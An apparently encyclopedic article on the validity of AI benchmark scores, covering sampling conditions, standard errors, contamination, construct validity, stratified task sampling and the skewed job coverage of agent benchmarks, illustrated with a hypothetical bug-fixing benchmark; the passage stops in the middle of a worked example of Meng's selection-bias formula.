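# Threats to validity in AI benchmarks: task selection, test conditions, change over time and independence from training data

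## What a benchmark score estimates and how it can mislead

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure and compare AI systems, and companies quote the scores when they release a new model. A score records how many of the tasks one system got right on one occasion. People usually use it to support a broader claim, such as that a model can do a programmer's job or is better than a competitor. That claim can be wrong even when every answer was scored accurately. The tasks may be unrepresentative, the result may depend on how the testers ran the test, the test or the world may have changed since, or the tasks may have been in the model's training data.

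Benchmarking took its modern form in the late 1980s. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace it to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had spent years funding work on translation and object recognition that did not deliver what it promised, and wanted to know whether anything had improved. DARPA responded with the Common Task Framework, in which researchers used public data to build a system for a narrow problem, and the system was scored on data they had not seen. Researchers now use scores from such tests to support the broad claims about general ability that the framework was supposed to replace.

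### Computing a score

A hypothetical benchmark has 400 bug-fixing tasks, ten from each of 40 code repositories (a repository holds a software project's files and their change history). For each task, the model receives a copy of the repository from before a past bug fix, along with a description of the bug. The model edits the code, and a program then runs tests that fail on the broken code and should pass on repaired code. The task counts as solved if all the tests pass. Model A solves 248 tasks (62%), and Model B solves 232 (58%).

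Each model runs in a harness during the test. The harness is the software that supplies the prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits. Strictly speaking, 62% is the score of model A in its harness.

Machine-learning papers often state the result as an error rather than a success rate. The empirical error is the average error over the test set:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the system under test, n the number of tasks, xᵢ a task and yᵢ its correct answer. The metric ℓ assigns an error to each response, and the formula averages these errors over the n tasks. When each task is either solved or unsolved, ℓ is 0 for a success and 1 for a failure, so accuracy is one minus the empirical error. Model A's empirical error is 152/400 = 0.38 and model B's is 168/400 = 0.42.

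Many AI systems respond differently when they repeat a task, so model A might solve 245 or 251 tasks on a second run. Its benchmark accuracy is the success rate it would average over many runs on these 400 tasks. This rate still only measures performance on 400 old bugs, which few people care about in themselves.

### From the test to the population

What people care about is the expected error, the average over the whole population of tasks that the benchmark is supposed to stand for:

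R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

X and Y are now a task and its answer picked at random from that population, and E denotes the long-run average. One minus this quantity is the system's generalized accuracy. Nobody can observe it directly, because the population includes all the tasks left out of the test.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify reading the empirical error as an estimate of the expected error. The independence condition requires the test data to be independent of the model, so developers may not train on them, for example. The sampling condition requires the tasks to be separate random draws from the same distribution. The size condition requires enough tasks for the average error to be close to the expected error.

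A program that stored the 400 reference repairs would have an empirical error of zero but would fix almost no other bugs. The law of large numbers guarantees that the average of a growing sample approaches the average of the distribution it was drawn from, but not that of any other distribution. With four tasks instead of 400, the score would depend mostly on luck.

These conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones will sometimes do. The estimate can remain usable despite some dependence between the model and the test data, though the margin of error may grow considerably, and the test then needs more tasks. A random sample from a finite population can replace the idealized distribution. For data that arrive over time, statisticians may assume that the statistical properties of the process generating them stay the same. The number of tasks needed depends on the claim. Distinguishing a model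 that scores 62% from one that scores 58% takes many more tasks than distinguishing it from one that scores 20%. No direct test of the sampling condition exists. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat it as a guide to collecting data and as a limit on the population to which a score can be generalized.

Whether a test is large enough, by contrast, is mostly arithmetic. Each task contributes a 1 or a 0 to the score. If the true success rate is p, one such result has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score:

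SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Model A's standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/400) = 0.024, or about 2.4 percentage points, and model B's is about 2.5. By the usual convention of two standard errors either way, model A's generalized accuracy could plausibly lie between 57% and 67%, a range that includes model B's score. Quadrupling the benchmark to 1,600 tasks would only halve the standard error. The formula also probably understates the standard error here, because it treats every task as an independent draw. Ten bugs from one repository share a codebase, so a model that handles one is more likely to handle the others.

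Chance can also decide which model ranks first in real contests. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 models to predict life outcomes for 15-year-olds. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when the organizers resampled the test data to simulate a fresh draw, the top-ranked model changed in more than half of the resamples for school grades and in nearly a quarter for grit, a psychological measure of perseverance.

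A small standard error means that chance in the selection of tasks probably had little effect on the score, but it doesn't account for other sources of error. With 40,000 independent tasks from the same kinds of repository, model A's standard error would be about a quarter of a percentage point, yet its score would be no better a guide to its performance on other kinds of repository.

### Internal, external and construct validity

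Social scientists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. A teaching method that works in six schools may not work in the rest of the country. According to *Social Experiments* (Cook and Shadish, 1994), the psychologist Donald Campbell had two concerns in 1957. He distrusted the causal conclusions that researchers were drawing in the field, and he doubted that laboratory findings would hold outside the laboratory. He coined the term "internal validity" for the first concern and "external validity" for the second.

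*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) distinguishes internal from external validity. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made the difference in a particular experiment. External validity concerns which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to. Campbell and Stanley called internal validity the minimum needed to interpret an experiment. They likened external validity to the philosophical problem of induction, because the question of how far an effect extends can never be completely answered.

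In a benchmark comparison, the "treatment" is the choice of model and the "effect" is the four-point gap between A and B. Suppose model A had an hour for each bug and model B had twenty minutes. The gap might then come from the extra time, so the comparison would lack internal validity. Suppose instead that both had an hour, but the programmers who will use them wait five minutes at most. The comparison would then be fair, but its result might not hold for those programmers, in which case it would lack external validity.

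In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues collected evaluation failures from 107 survey papers and applied the terms internal and external validity to machine learning. They use internal validity for problems within a single benchmark, such as wrong labels, too few test cases, or test data that leaked into training. External validity is whether progress on the benchmark carries over to other problems.

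The property a benchmark is meant to measure is called its construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about that property. One example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems that many developers have used to test language models. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and an answer is scored as correct only if it exactly matches the right one. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about using its scores to support claims about logical reasoning in general.

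Campbell originally counted such questions of labelling as part of external validity. In 1979 he and Thomas Cook separated the two, keeping "external" for generalization to populations of people and settings. The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach then made a distinction that matters more for benchmarks. As Cook and Shadish explain it, he distinguished generalizing from a sample to the population it represents from extrapolating to a plainly different population. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat these as separate steps in reasoning from a score, each with its own conditions. They borrow a procedure from educational testing, which is to state the claim first and then defend each step.

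### Four threats to the larger claim

The Campbell tradition also produced a list of specific threats to validity, which Cook and Shadish say drew far less criticism than the tradition's broad categories. In later versions of the list, three of the limits on generalizing are interactions of the treatment with selection, setting and history, meaning that the size of the effect depends on these factors. Trochim, in *External Validity*, puts this more plainly by asking whether the conclusion would hold for other persons, in other places and at other times.

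Selection was an issue in *Screening Mammography & Breast Cancer Mortality*, a meta-analysis of programs that introduced breast-cancer screening region by region. Policymakers did not choose the early regions at random and presumably favored places where the program was likely to succeed, so its effect there may overstate its effect elsewhere.

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, illustrate the role of setting with Endostatin, a drug that a Boston laboratory reported in the 1990s to shrink tumors. Other respected researchers could not reproduce the result, even with drug shipped from Boston, until they traveled there to learn how to make, store and inject it. A good harness can contain similar know-how. Closer to the running example, *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (2025)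 compared students with professional programmers at fixing bugs. It acknowledges a possible interaction with setting because the researchers had planted the bugs themselves.

History is the hardest of the three to design around, because a benchmark cannot include bugs that will first appear next year. An experimenter can in principle sample people or tasks randomly, but Cook and Shadish note that it is almost impossible to sample historical times randomly.

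The old list of threats to validity, which includes persons, setting and history, covers three of the four threats to a benchmark claim if we substitute tasks for persons, the harness for the setting, and the software of a given year for history. It does not cover the fourth, which is a lack of independence from training data.

| Threat | Counterpart in the Campbell tradition | Condition it breaks | Example in the bug-fixing test |
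| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skewed choice of tasks | Interaction with selection | Sampling: the tasks come from a different mix than the claim covers | All 40 repositories are popular and well documented; the user's code is neither |
| Test conditions | Interaction with setting | Sampling: the test covers only some of the conditions in the claim | The harness allows ten retries; the user's tool allows one |
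| Change over time | Interaction with history | Sampling: the tasks come from an earlier distribution, or from several | The bugs date from 2023; the claim is about software written now |
| Lack of independence | None among the external threats | Independence | The repairs were in model A's training data |

A test can satisfy the sampling condition for its own distribution but not for the distribution the claim is about, so Freiesleben and Zezulka require separate evidence for extrapolation. The table omits the size condition because having too few tasks makes a score noisy without systematically raising or lowering it.

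A skewed choice of tasks can reverse a ranking. Suppose that half of the 400 tasks come from web applications and half from numerical software. Model A solves 140 of the 200 web tasks (70%) and 108 of the 200 numerical tasks (54%). Model B solves 112 (56%) and 120 (60%). The totals are still 248 and 232. If 80% of a company's bugs are numerical, model A's expected rate is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 54 = 57.2% and model B's is 0.2 × 56 + 0.8 × 60 = 59.2%, so the company should prefer model B despite its lower benchmark score.

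Test conditions, including the details of scoring, can matter as much. BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, depends on settings that papers often leave out. Liao and colleagues cite evidence that changing these settings can move a result by as much as 1.8 points. On one translation dataset, the gap between first and second place was 0.14 points.

A lack of independence is a different problem because it distorts the estimate even for tasks exactly like those in the test. Liao and colleagues therefore classify contaminated data and repeated use of a test set as threats to internal validity. The closest threat on Campbell and Stanley's list, also an internal one, is "testing", the effect of taking one test on the scores of a second.

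Even a small leak of test tasks into the training data can noticeably raise a score. A model exactly as good as model B has a 58% chance of fixing any new bug. If it has memorized the repairs for 40 of the 400 tasks, it will solve those 40 and, on average, 58% of the other 360, for a total of about 249, or 62%. Model A's whole lead could therefore come from having seen a tenth of the test. Leaks of that size happen. In CIFAR-100, a widely used collection of small labelled images, 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set, and Liao and colleagues report that removing them lowered performance by as much as 14% in relative terms.

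It can be hard to tell from outside which condition has failed. In 2019, a team led by Benjamin Recht built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, following the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images. The team attributed the drop to slight differences in how the two sets of images were sampled. If the old test had lost its independence because researchers had spent years tuning their methods to it, the gap should not have shrunk for newer models, but it did. The order of the models stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from this and similar studies that ImageNet supports claims about which image classifier is better much more firmly than claims about how often one will be right.

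### What benchmark papers report

Most benchmark papers give readers little information for checking these conditions. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They used a keyword search to narrow these to 2,189, then GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow them to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected the 445 that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and coded how each defined its construct, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its claims.

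Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, nothing would show whether a gap like the one between 62% and 58% exceeded chance. Just 17.1% chose any tasks by random sampling, the method that comes closest to meeting the sampling condition. Slightly more than half (53.4%) presented evidence for construct validity. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, with "harmlessness" a typical case.

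The review's percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That much disagreement could easily change the share of definitions coded as "contested". It is less likely to have hidden a large number of statistical tests, because a paper either contains one or does not. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without formal peer review, so its figures describe academic practice up to 2024 and may not hold for the benchmarks companies cite when they launch a model.

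## Writing down the claim the score must support

"Model A is better than model B" could mean that A did better on the 400 bug-fixing tasks, that it would do better on similar tasks, or that it is better at maintaining software. The scores of 62% and 58% support the first claim far more strongly than the last. Educational testing has a procedure for working out how well scores support each claim. It comes from the measurement specialist Michael Kane and the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, and Freiesleben and Zezulka adapted it to benchmarks.

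On this approach, validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a test, not of the test itself. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Some theorists instead treat validity as a property of the instrument, so that a thermometer is valid because temperature causes its reading. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two views compatible, since one concerns what validity is and the other how to establish it.

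### The four steps

Freiesleben and Zezulka try out the procedure on the Fragile Families Challenge, where all the models predicted the teenagers' lives poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for layoffs.

1. State the inference, including its scope and any intermediate steps. Here the proposed inference is that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.
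2. List the conditions that each step needs. The result would have to hold for other people and other outcomes, the models would have to come close to the best possible predictions, and the survey would have to have recorded the facts that matter.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition. The models covered the methods available at the time, but they had data on only 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each. Researchers who later interviewed 40 of the families found influences that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong social network outside her immediate family. Another study, of people in their 40s, reached 0.53 for hourly wages.
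4. Narrow the claim to fit the evidence, then go through the steps again. Freiesleben and Zezulka settle for saying that predictions from the data researchers usually have will often beat chance but remain poor, especially for young and marginalized people.

Kane compares the steps in such an argument to the spans of a bridge, which is unusable if any span fails. Effort should therefore go to the weakest step.

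### Three claims from one pair of scores

Suppose the 400 bugs date from 2023 and come from popular, well-documented repositories. The testers ran both models in October 2026 in the same harness, which allowed an hour and ten retries per bug. The three claims then cover the following.

| | A beats B on these 400 tasks | A beats B on similar tasks | A is better at software maintenance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
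| Tasks | The 400 bugs | All bugs that meet the same selection rules | All maintenance work, including reviewing changes and upgrading libraries |
| Systems | The two tested versions, in this harness | The same | Both models, in whatever tools programmers use |
| Conditions | An hour and ten retries per bug | The same | Ordinary working conditions, often on private code |
| Dates | Bugs from 2023, models as they were in October 2026 | The same | Software and models in current use |
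| What would refute it | B matches or beats A on average over many runs, or grading errors explain the gap | B matches or beats A on a large fresh sample of such bugs | B does better at most other maintenance work, or programmers find its repairs more useful |

Contamination affects these claims differently. If model A had memorized 40 of the repairs, it would still beat model B on these 400 tasks, so the first claim would still be true. The second claim might also be true, but the score would no longer be evidence for it, because the claim is about unseen bugs. Only a new test could show whether it is true.

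The third claim has all the requirements of the second, and others besides. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the next step extrapolation. It requires that results stay similar on other relevant tests and that a score on one metric be informative about scores on others. A further step, conceptualization, connects the tests to the general task. It requires problems that capture what is essential to the task, data that represent its main varieties, and a metric that reflects good performance.

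The ImageNet contest shows how a metric can fall short. It gave each photograph one correct label, although about 20% of the images had several plausible ones. To compensate, it accepted any answer that included the official label among five guesses. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earned full credit. Similarly, a bug fix can pass every automated test and still leave code that the next programmer can't understand.

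A careful author who has only the two scores might write: "In October 2026, given an hour and ten retries per bug, model A fixed 62% of 400 bugs from 2023 in 40 popular repositories, and model B fixed 58%." Unlike "A is better at software maintenance", this claim has enough detail for readers to judge whether it applies to their own case. They would need more information to decide which model to buy. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a decision as a separate inference with its own conditions, one of which is that the decision rule reflect the drawbacks and benefits of acting on it. A company could accept that model A fixes slightly more bugs and still choose model B because it costs a fifth as much.

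### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The first claim concerns benchmark accuracy, which applies to a fixed set of items. The second concerns generalized accuracy, which applies to all potential items similar to those in the set. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues formally separated the two in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026.

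Suppose each model gave the same answers on every run. Their benchmark accuracies would be 62% and 58% with no margin of error, and the first claim would be settled. Generalized accuracy would still be uncertain by a few points, because another 400 bugs of the same kind could have been easier or harder for either model. Uncertainty therefore has to be calculated differently for the two quantities. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the agency's evaluation of 22 language models, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

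For that reason the evaluator should choose between them before the analysis. Someone who waits for the results can pick whichever quantity makes the difference significant, then describe it in words that suit the other. The choice also affects which data to collect. Running the same 400 bugs many times will estimate benchmark accuracy precisely, but it can't remove the uncertainty from having only 400 bugs. The evaluator also has to write down which tasks count as "similar", because no formula can determine that.

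Government evaluators have adopted the same order of work. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. It advises testers to state their purpose first, then define precisely what they are measuring and acknowledge what they leave out, because the definition limits the claims they can make afterwards.

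### Claims about things nobody can measure directly

Salaudeen and colleagues begin by asking whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is directly measurable, like the share of a model's repairs that a project's maintainers accept. A construct, like skill at software maintenance, is not. The wider the gap between what the testers measured and what they claim, the more evidence the claim needs. The framework sorts that evidence into five kinds of validity. Besides construct and external validity, these are:

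- content validity: the test covers the relevant material
- criterion validity: its scores predict some other, directly measurable result
- consequential validity: using it leads to good outcomes

Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that a model can answer questions like these depends mostly on content and external validity, and it helps that experts wrote the questions. To claim that the model can answer scientific questions in general, a developer would need to show that GPQA scores predict results on other tests, such as graduate examinations. Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA. A claim about general reasoning would also require construct validity, including evidence that the questions test reasoning and not just memorized knowledge.

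Both frameworks fit the claim to the evidence, but Salaudeen and colleagues offer a shortcut. If a score reliably predicts the criterion that matters, its users may not need a theory of the underlying ability. A software company could check whether models that rank higher on the bug-fixing benchmark also get more repairs accepted on its own code, without defining "maintenance skill". But a correlation among last year's models may not hold for a new one whose developer trained it to do well on the benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure takes more work, but it makes it easier to see which step has failed.

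### Do tests of the same ability agree?

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a method for checking a claim about a construct by comparing the test with other tests. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same construct, even when they use different methods. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different constructs. If the bug-fixing benchmark measures maintenance skill, its model rankings should agree closely with those from other maintenance tests and less closely with those from a general-knowledge quiz.

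Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. They ran 53 models on them and grouped the benchmarks under broad labels such as "reasoning", "knowledge" and "bias", because the original papers described their constructs so inconsistently. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which the ranking seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers. For every pair of the remaining 48 they calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. Without ties, it is

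ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

Benchmarks with the same capability label correlated no more strongly, on average, than benchmarks with different labels. The difference between the two average correlations was 0.00, excluding summarization, the only capability that was distinct from the others. The difference was −0.01 for models released before October 2024 and 0.00 for later ones, so the older, weaker models do not explain the result.

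Rankings are coarse, so Desai and colleagues also looked at answers to individual questions. They tested whether giving each model a separate ability score for each of two benchmarks predicted held-out answers better than a single shared score. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate scores raised AUC by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning, so separating reasoning from knowledge helped no more than separating two reasoning benchmarks.

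The method can detect a difference when there is one. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. Their rankings of models had an average correlation of −0.42, which is what we would expect if cautious models do well on the first and badly on the second.

The study also found that the method of scoring affected agreement between benchmarks. Shared use of a language model to grade free-text answers predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared label did. BBQ, a widely reported bias test, gave rankings closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John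 because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

### The problem of general ability

Such correlations are hard to interpret because some models are better than others at almost everything. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age.

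A hypothetical calculation shows how this could hide a real distinction. Suppose that 80% of the variance in models' scores comes from general ability, 5% from a specific ability such as reasoning or knowledge, and 15% from peculiarities of each benchmark. If these sources are independent, the ordinary correlation between two benchmarks equals the share of variance they have in common. Two reasoning benchmarks would correlate at 0.85, and a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark at 0.80, a gap that would be easy to miss. Now suppose the testers use only models of similar general ability, which reduces the variance from general ability from 80 units to 5 and leaves the other two sources at 5 and 15. The correlations become 10/25 = 0.40 and 5/25 = 0.20, and the gap is much easier to see.

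Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of different constructs does not account for general ability. They suggest that future work remove the main dimension the benchmarks share before comparing them. Until someone does, their result doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same in language models. It still weakens a developer's claim that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is evidence of reasoning in particular, because the rankings look the same as those from a knowledge test. Models A and B are only four points apart, so the most useful evidence would come from comparing maintenance tests across models with about the same overall ability as these two.

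### Validity in the EU code of practice

Regulators now address validity too. The European Union's AI Act imposes obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only that chapter.

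*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets a standard of "high scientific and technical rigour" for model evaluations, which consists of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Companies may show internal validity by, for example, using large enough samples and keeping test data out of training. For external validity, they may document how the test environment differs from the real world. Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The code does not list construct validity, but it says results should serve as a proxy for a model's behavior outside the test. A company can hardly defend a proxy without specifying the behavior it stands for.

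## Drawing tasks that represent the claim

Suppose a large software company wants to know what share of its own bugs a model could fix. The benchmark's 400 bugs from popular public repositories can't provide that figure, because nobody drew them from the company's bugs. Survey statisticians would recommend a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. In a simple random sample, the simplest kind, those chances are equal. Most benchmarks are nonprobability samples, whose selection chances are unknown. *We need to talk about nonprobability samples* (Boyd, Powney and Pescott, 2023) contrasts the two types and gives wildlife sightings sent in by volunteers as an example of the second.

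### From a list to a weighted score

The first step is to make a sampling frame, a list of everything that could be selected. The company's frame might be the 20,000 bugs that its programmers fixed in 2025. Bugs they never fixed are missing from the list, so the score won't apply to them.

Practical limits often shrink a frame further. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) evaluates programs that decide which language model should handle a request, partly using tasks from WebArena, a benchmark set on simulated websites. The paper reports that the testers could host only two of the sites, which cut the 812 tasks to 367, and that they then took the first 100 in file order. The result may not hold for the other sites, or even for the other 267 tasks if file order is related to difficulty.

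The second step is to divide the frame into strata, groups that probably differ in difficulty or that need separate results. The company might have 10,000 bugs in web applications, 8,000 in numerical software and 2,000 in device drivers, the programs that let a computer control its hardware. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) list 18 office-work activities that could serve as strata, such as analysis and record-keeping. They warn that a benchmark named after a whole profession may sample only a small part of its work.

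The third step is to draw bugs at random within each stratum. Drawing 400 bugs in proportion to the strata would yield only 40 from drivers. If the model fixes about 30% of driver bugs, the rate measured on those 40 would have a standard error of 7 points. The company might therefore draw 120 driver bugs, 160 web bugs and 120 numerical bugs, which would reduce the standard error for driver bugs to about 4 points.

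The last step corrects for the uneven draw. Each task gets a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. A web bug had a chance of 160 in 10,000, so it stands for 62.5 bugs. The estimated success rate is

(1/N) × Σ wⱼyⱼ

where N is the size of the frame, wⱼ is the weight of task j, and yⱼ is 1 if the model solved it and 0 if not. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

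| Stratum | Bugs in frame | Tasks drawn | Weight | Solved | Estimated fixes in frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web applications | 10,000 | 160 | 62.5 | 112 (70%) | 7,000 |
| Numerical software | 8,000 | 120 | 66.7 | 66 (55%) | 4,400 |
| Device drivers | 2,000 | 120 | 16.7 | 36 (30%) | 600 |

The model solved 214 of the 400 tasks, or 53.5%, but the weighted estimate is 12,000 of 20,000, or 60%. The unweighted score is too low because drivers, the hardest stratum, make up 30% of the sample but only 10% of the frame. Oversampling them slightly raises the standard error of the overall estimate, from 2.4 points for a simple random sample of 400 to 2.6 points.

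Strata can be much finer than this. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, drew 240 outputs from a frozen list of 1,440 graded outputs to check its automatic graders against human readers. The sample had equal numbers from each modality and each level of difficulty. Within each level of difficulty, it included at least two outputs from every score range that had any, so the check included complete failures.

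### When a stratum has no tasks

Suppose the testers lack the hardware to run driver bugs and leave them out. Weighting the other two strata gives an estimated success rate of 63.3% (11,400 of 18,000), but only for web and numerical bugs. Across all 20,000 bugs, the success rate could be anywhere from 57%, if the model can't fix any driver bugs, to 67%, if it can fix them all. Weighting can't narrow that range because there are no driver results to weight, so the testers would have to test some driver bugs or assume something about how the model does on them.

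*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), an audit of command-line tasks, reweighted its results so that each task category counted in its original proportion. In two of the datasets, however, the sampled categories covered only 42% and 78% of the original tasks, so the reweighted results leave out the rest.

Weights also fail if the selection within a stratum was skewed, for example if the testers picked the driver bugs with the clearest descriptions. When nobody knows the chances of selection, researchers can estimate them with a statistical model and weight by the estimates. Boyd and colleagues think this is worth doing but caution that it is hard to tell whether it has worked. In ecology, such corrections have sometimes made predictions worse.

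### Four ways to choose tasks

Random sampling takes more preparation than the usual alternatives, but it supports wider claims.

| Method | Cost | What the score supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random sample | Needs a full list, and testers must make every selected task runnable, however awkward | An average for the whole frame, with a margin of error |
| Stratified random sample | The same, plus sorting the list into strata | The same, plus results for small groups |
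| Expert-written tasks | Hours of specialists' time for each task | Performance on these tasks; a wider claim needs an argument that they are typical |
| Convenience sample | Low, because the tasks and often the answers already exist | Performance on these tasks; a wider claim is mostly guesswork |

Expert-written tasks are often the only option when the real work is confidential or nobody has a list of it. The best-known example is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI built to test models on economically valuable work. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The occupations come from an explicit list, but the tasks are not a random sample of what people in those occupations do. A model that matched the experts on half of the tasks might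 therefore match them on much more or much less of their work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks and 36 occupations, and states that the new set is not weighted by GDP.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 55.2% used, at least in part, targeted sampling, where developers define a range of tasks and choose from it strategically. Selecting every item that met set criteria was also common (46.2%). Convenience sampling was the only method in 12.3% and one of several in another 27.0%. Only 7.0% relied on random sampling alone.

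Convenience samples can be skewed in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition whose questions are often used in benchmarks. Contestants may not use calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

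### Which kinds of work agent benchmarks cover

The same preference for convenient tasks may explain which jobs benchmarks cover. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks) with the US labor market. They described the market using O\*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations. From it they built one classification by field of work, with 23 job families at the top level, and another by skill, with 41 detailed skills such as "getting information".

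The benchmarks held 72,342 tasks. Many were near-duplicates, so the team worked through the larger benchmarks in batches of five tasks and stopped when new batches added little variety. That left 10,288 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 assigned each one to the fields and skills it involved. People also checked a sample, and agreement was about 90%.

The tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, mostly programming, a field that Wang and colleagues put at 7.6% of US employment. Other fields do most of their work on computers too, yet they barely appeared:

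| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

The benchmarks covered skills just as unevenly, concentrating on getting information and working with computers. These skills account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when jobs are weighted by how much each skill matters in them. Few tasks involved interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs.

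Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark developers favor work they can describe in a short instruction and check automatically. A bug fix often comes with tests that a program can run, while judging a legal memo takes a lawyer's time. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against others. Developers might also concentrate on programming because, as Wang and colleagues point out, software can speed up work in many other fields.

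The study's percentages depend partly on its sampling. The team chose which benchmarks to include, and its stopping rule limited how many tasks counted from large ones, so 12,251 online-shopping tasks from one benchmark count as 300. The shortage of management and legal tasks is probably too large for these choices to explain.

A builder who wants to fill such gaps should look at the proportion of tasks in each category as well as coverage, because a single task is enough to count a category as covered. By that measure, the benchmarks together covered 56.5% of the field classification and 85.4% of the skill classification. GDPval had the highest coverage, although it has only 220 public tasks.

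### How weak selection causes large errors

If tasks that are easy to grade are also easier for models, a benchmark made of them will overstate what models can do. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the size of such errors:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the number of tasks in the population and n the number in the sample. The standard deviation σ measures how much outcomes vary across the population. ρ is the correlation, across the population, between whether a task is in the sample (1 or 0) and whether the model would solve it (1 or 0). It is positive if tasks the model would solve are more likely to be selected.

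The error equals the covariance between selection and outcome, divided by the sampled fraction f = n/N. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of selection is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ, which is the formula above. The formula holds for any method of choosing the sample.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 possible tasks, of which the model would solve half, so that σ is 0.5. A benchmark has 400 of them, and the correlation is 0.005. Then:

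error = 0.005 × √(999,600/400) × 0.5 = 0.005 × 50 × 0.5 = 0.125

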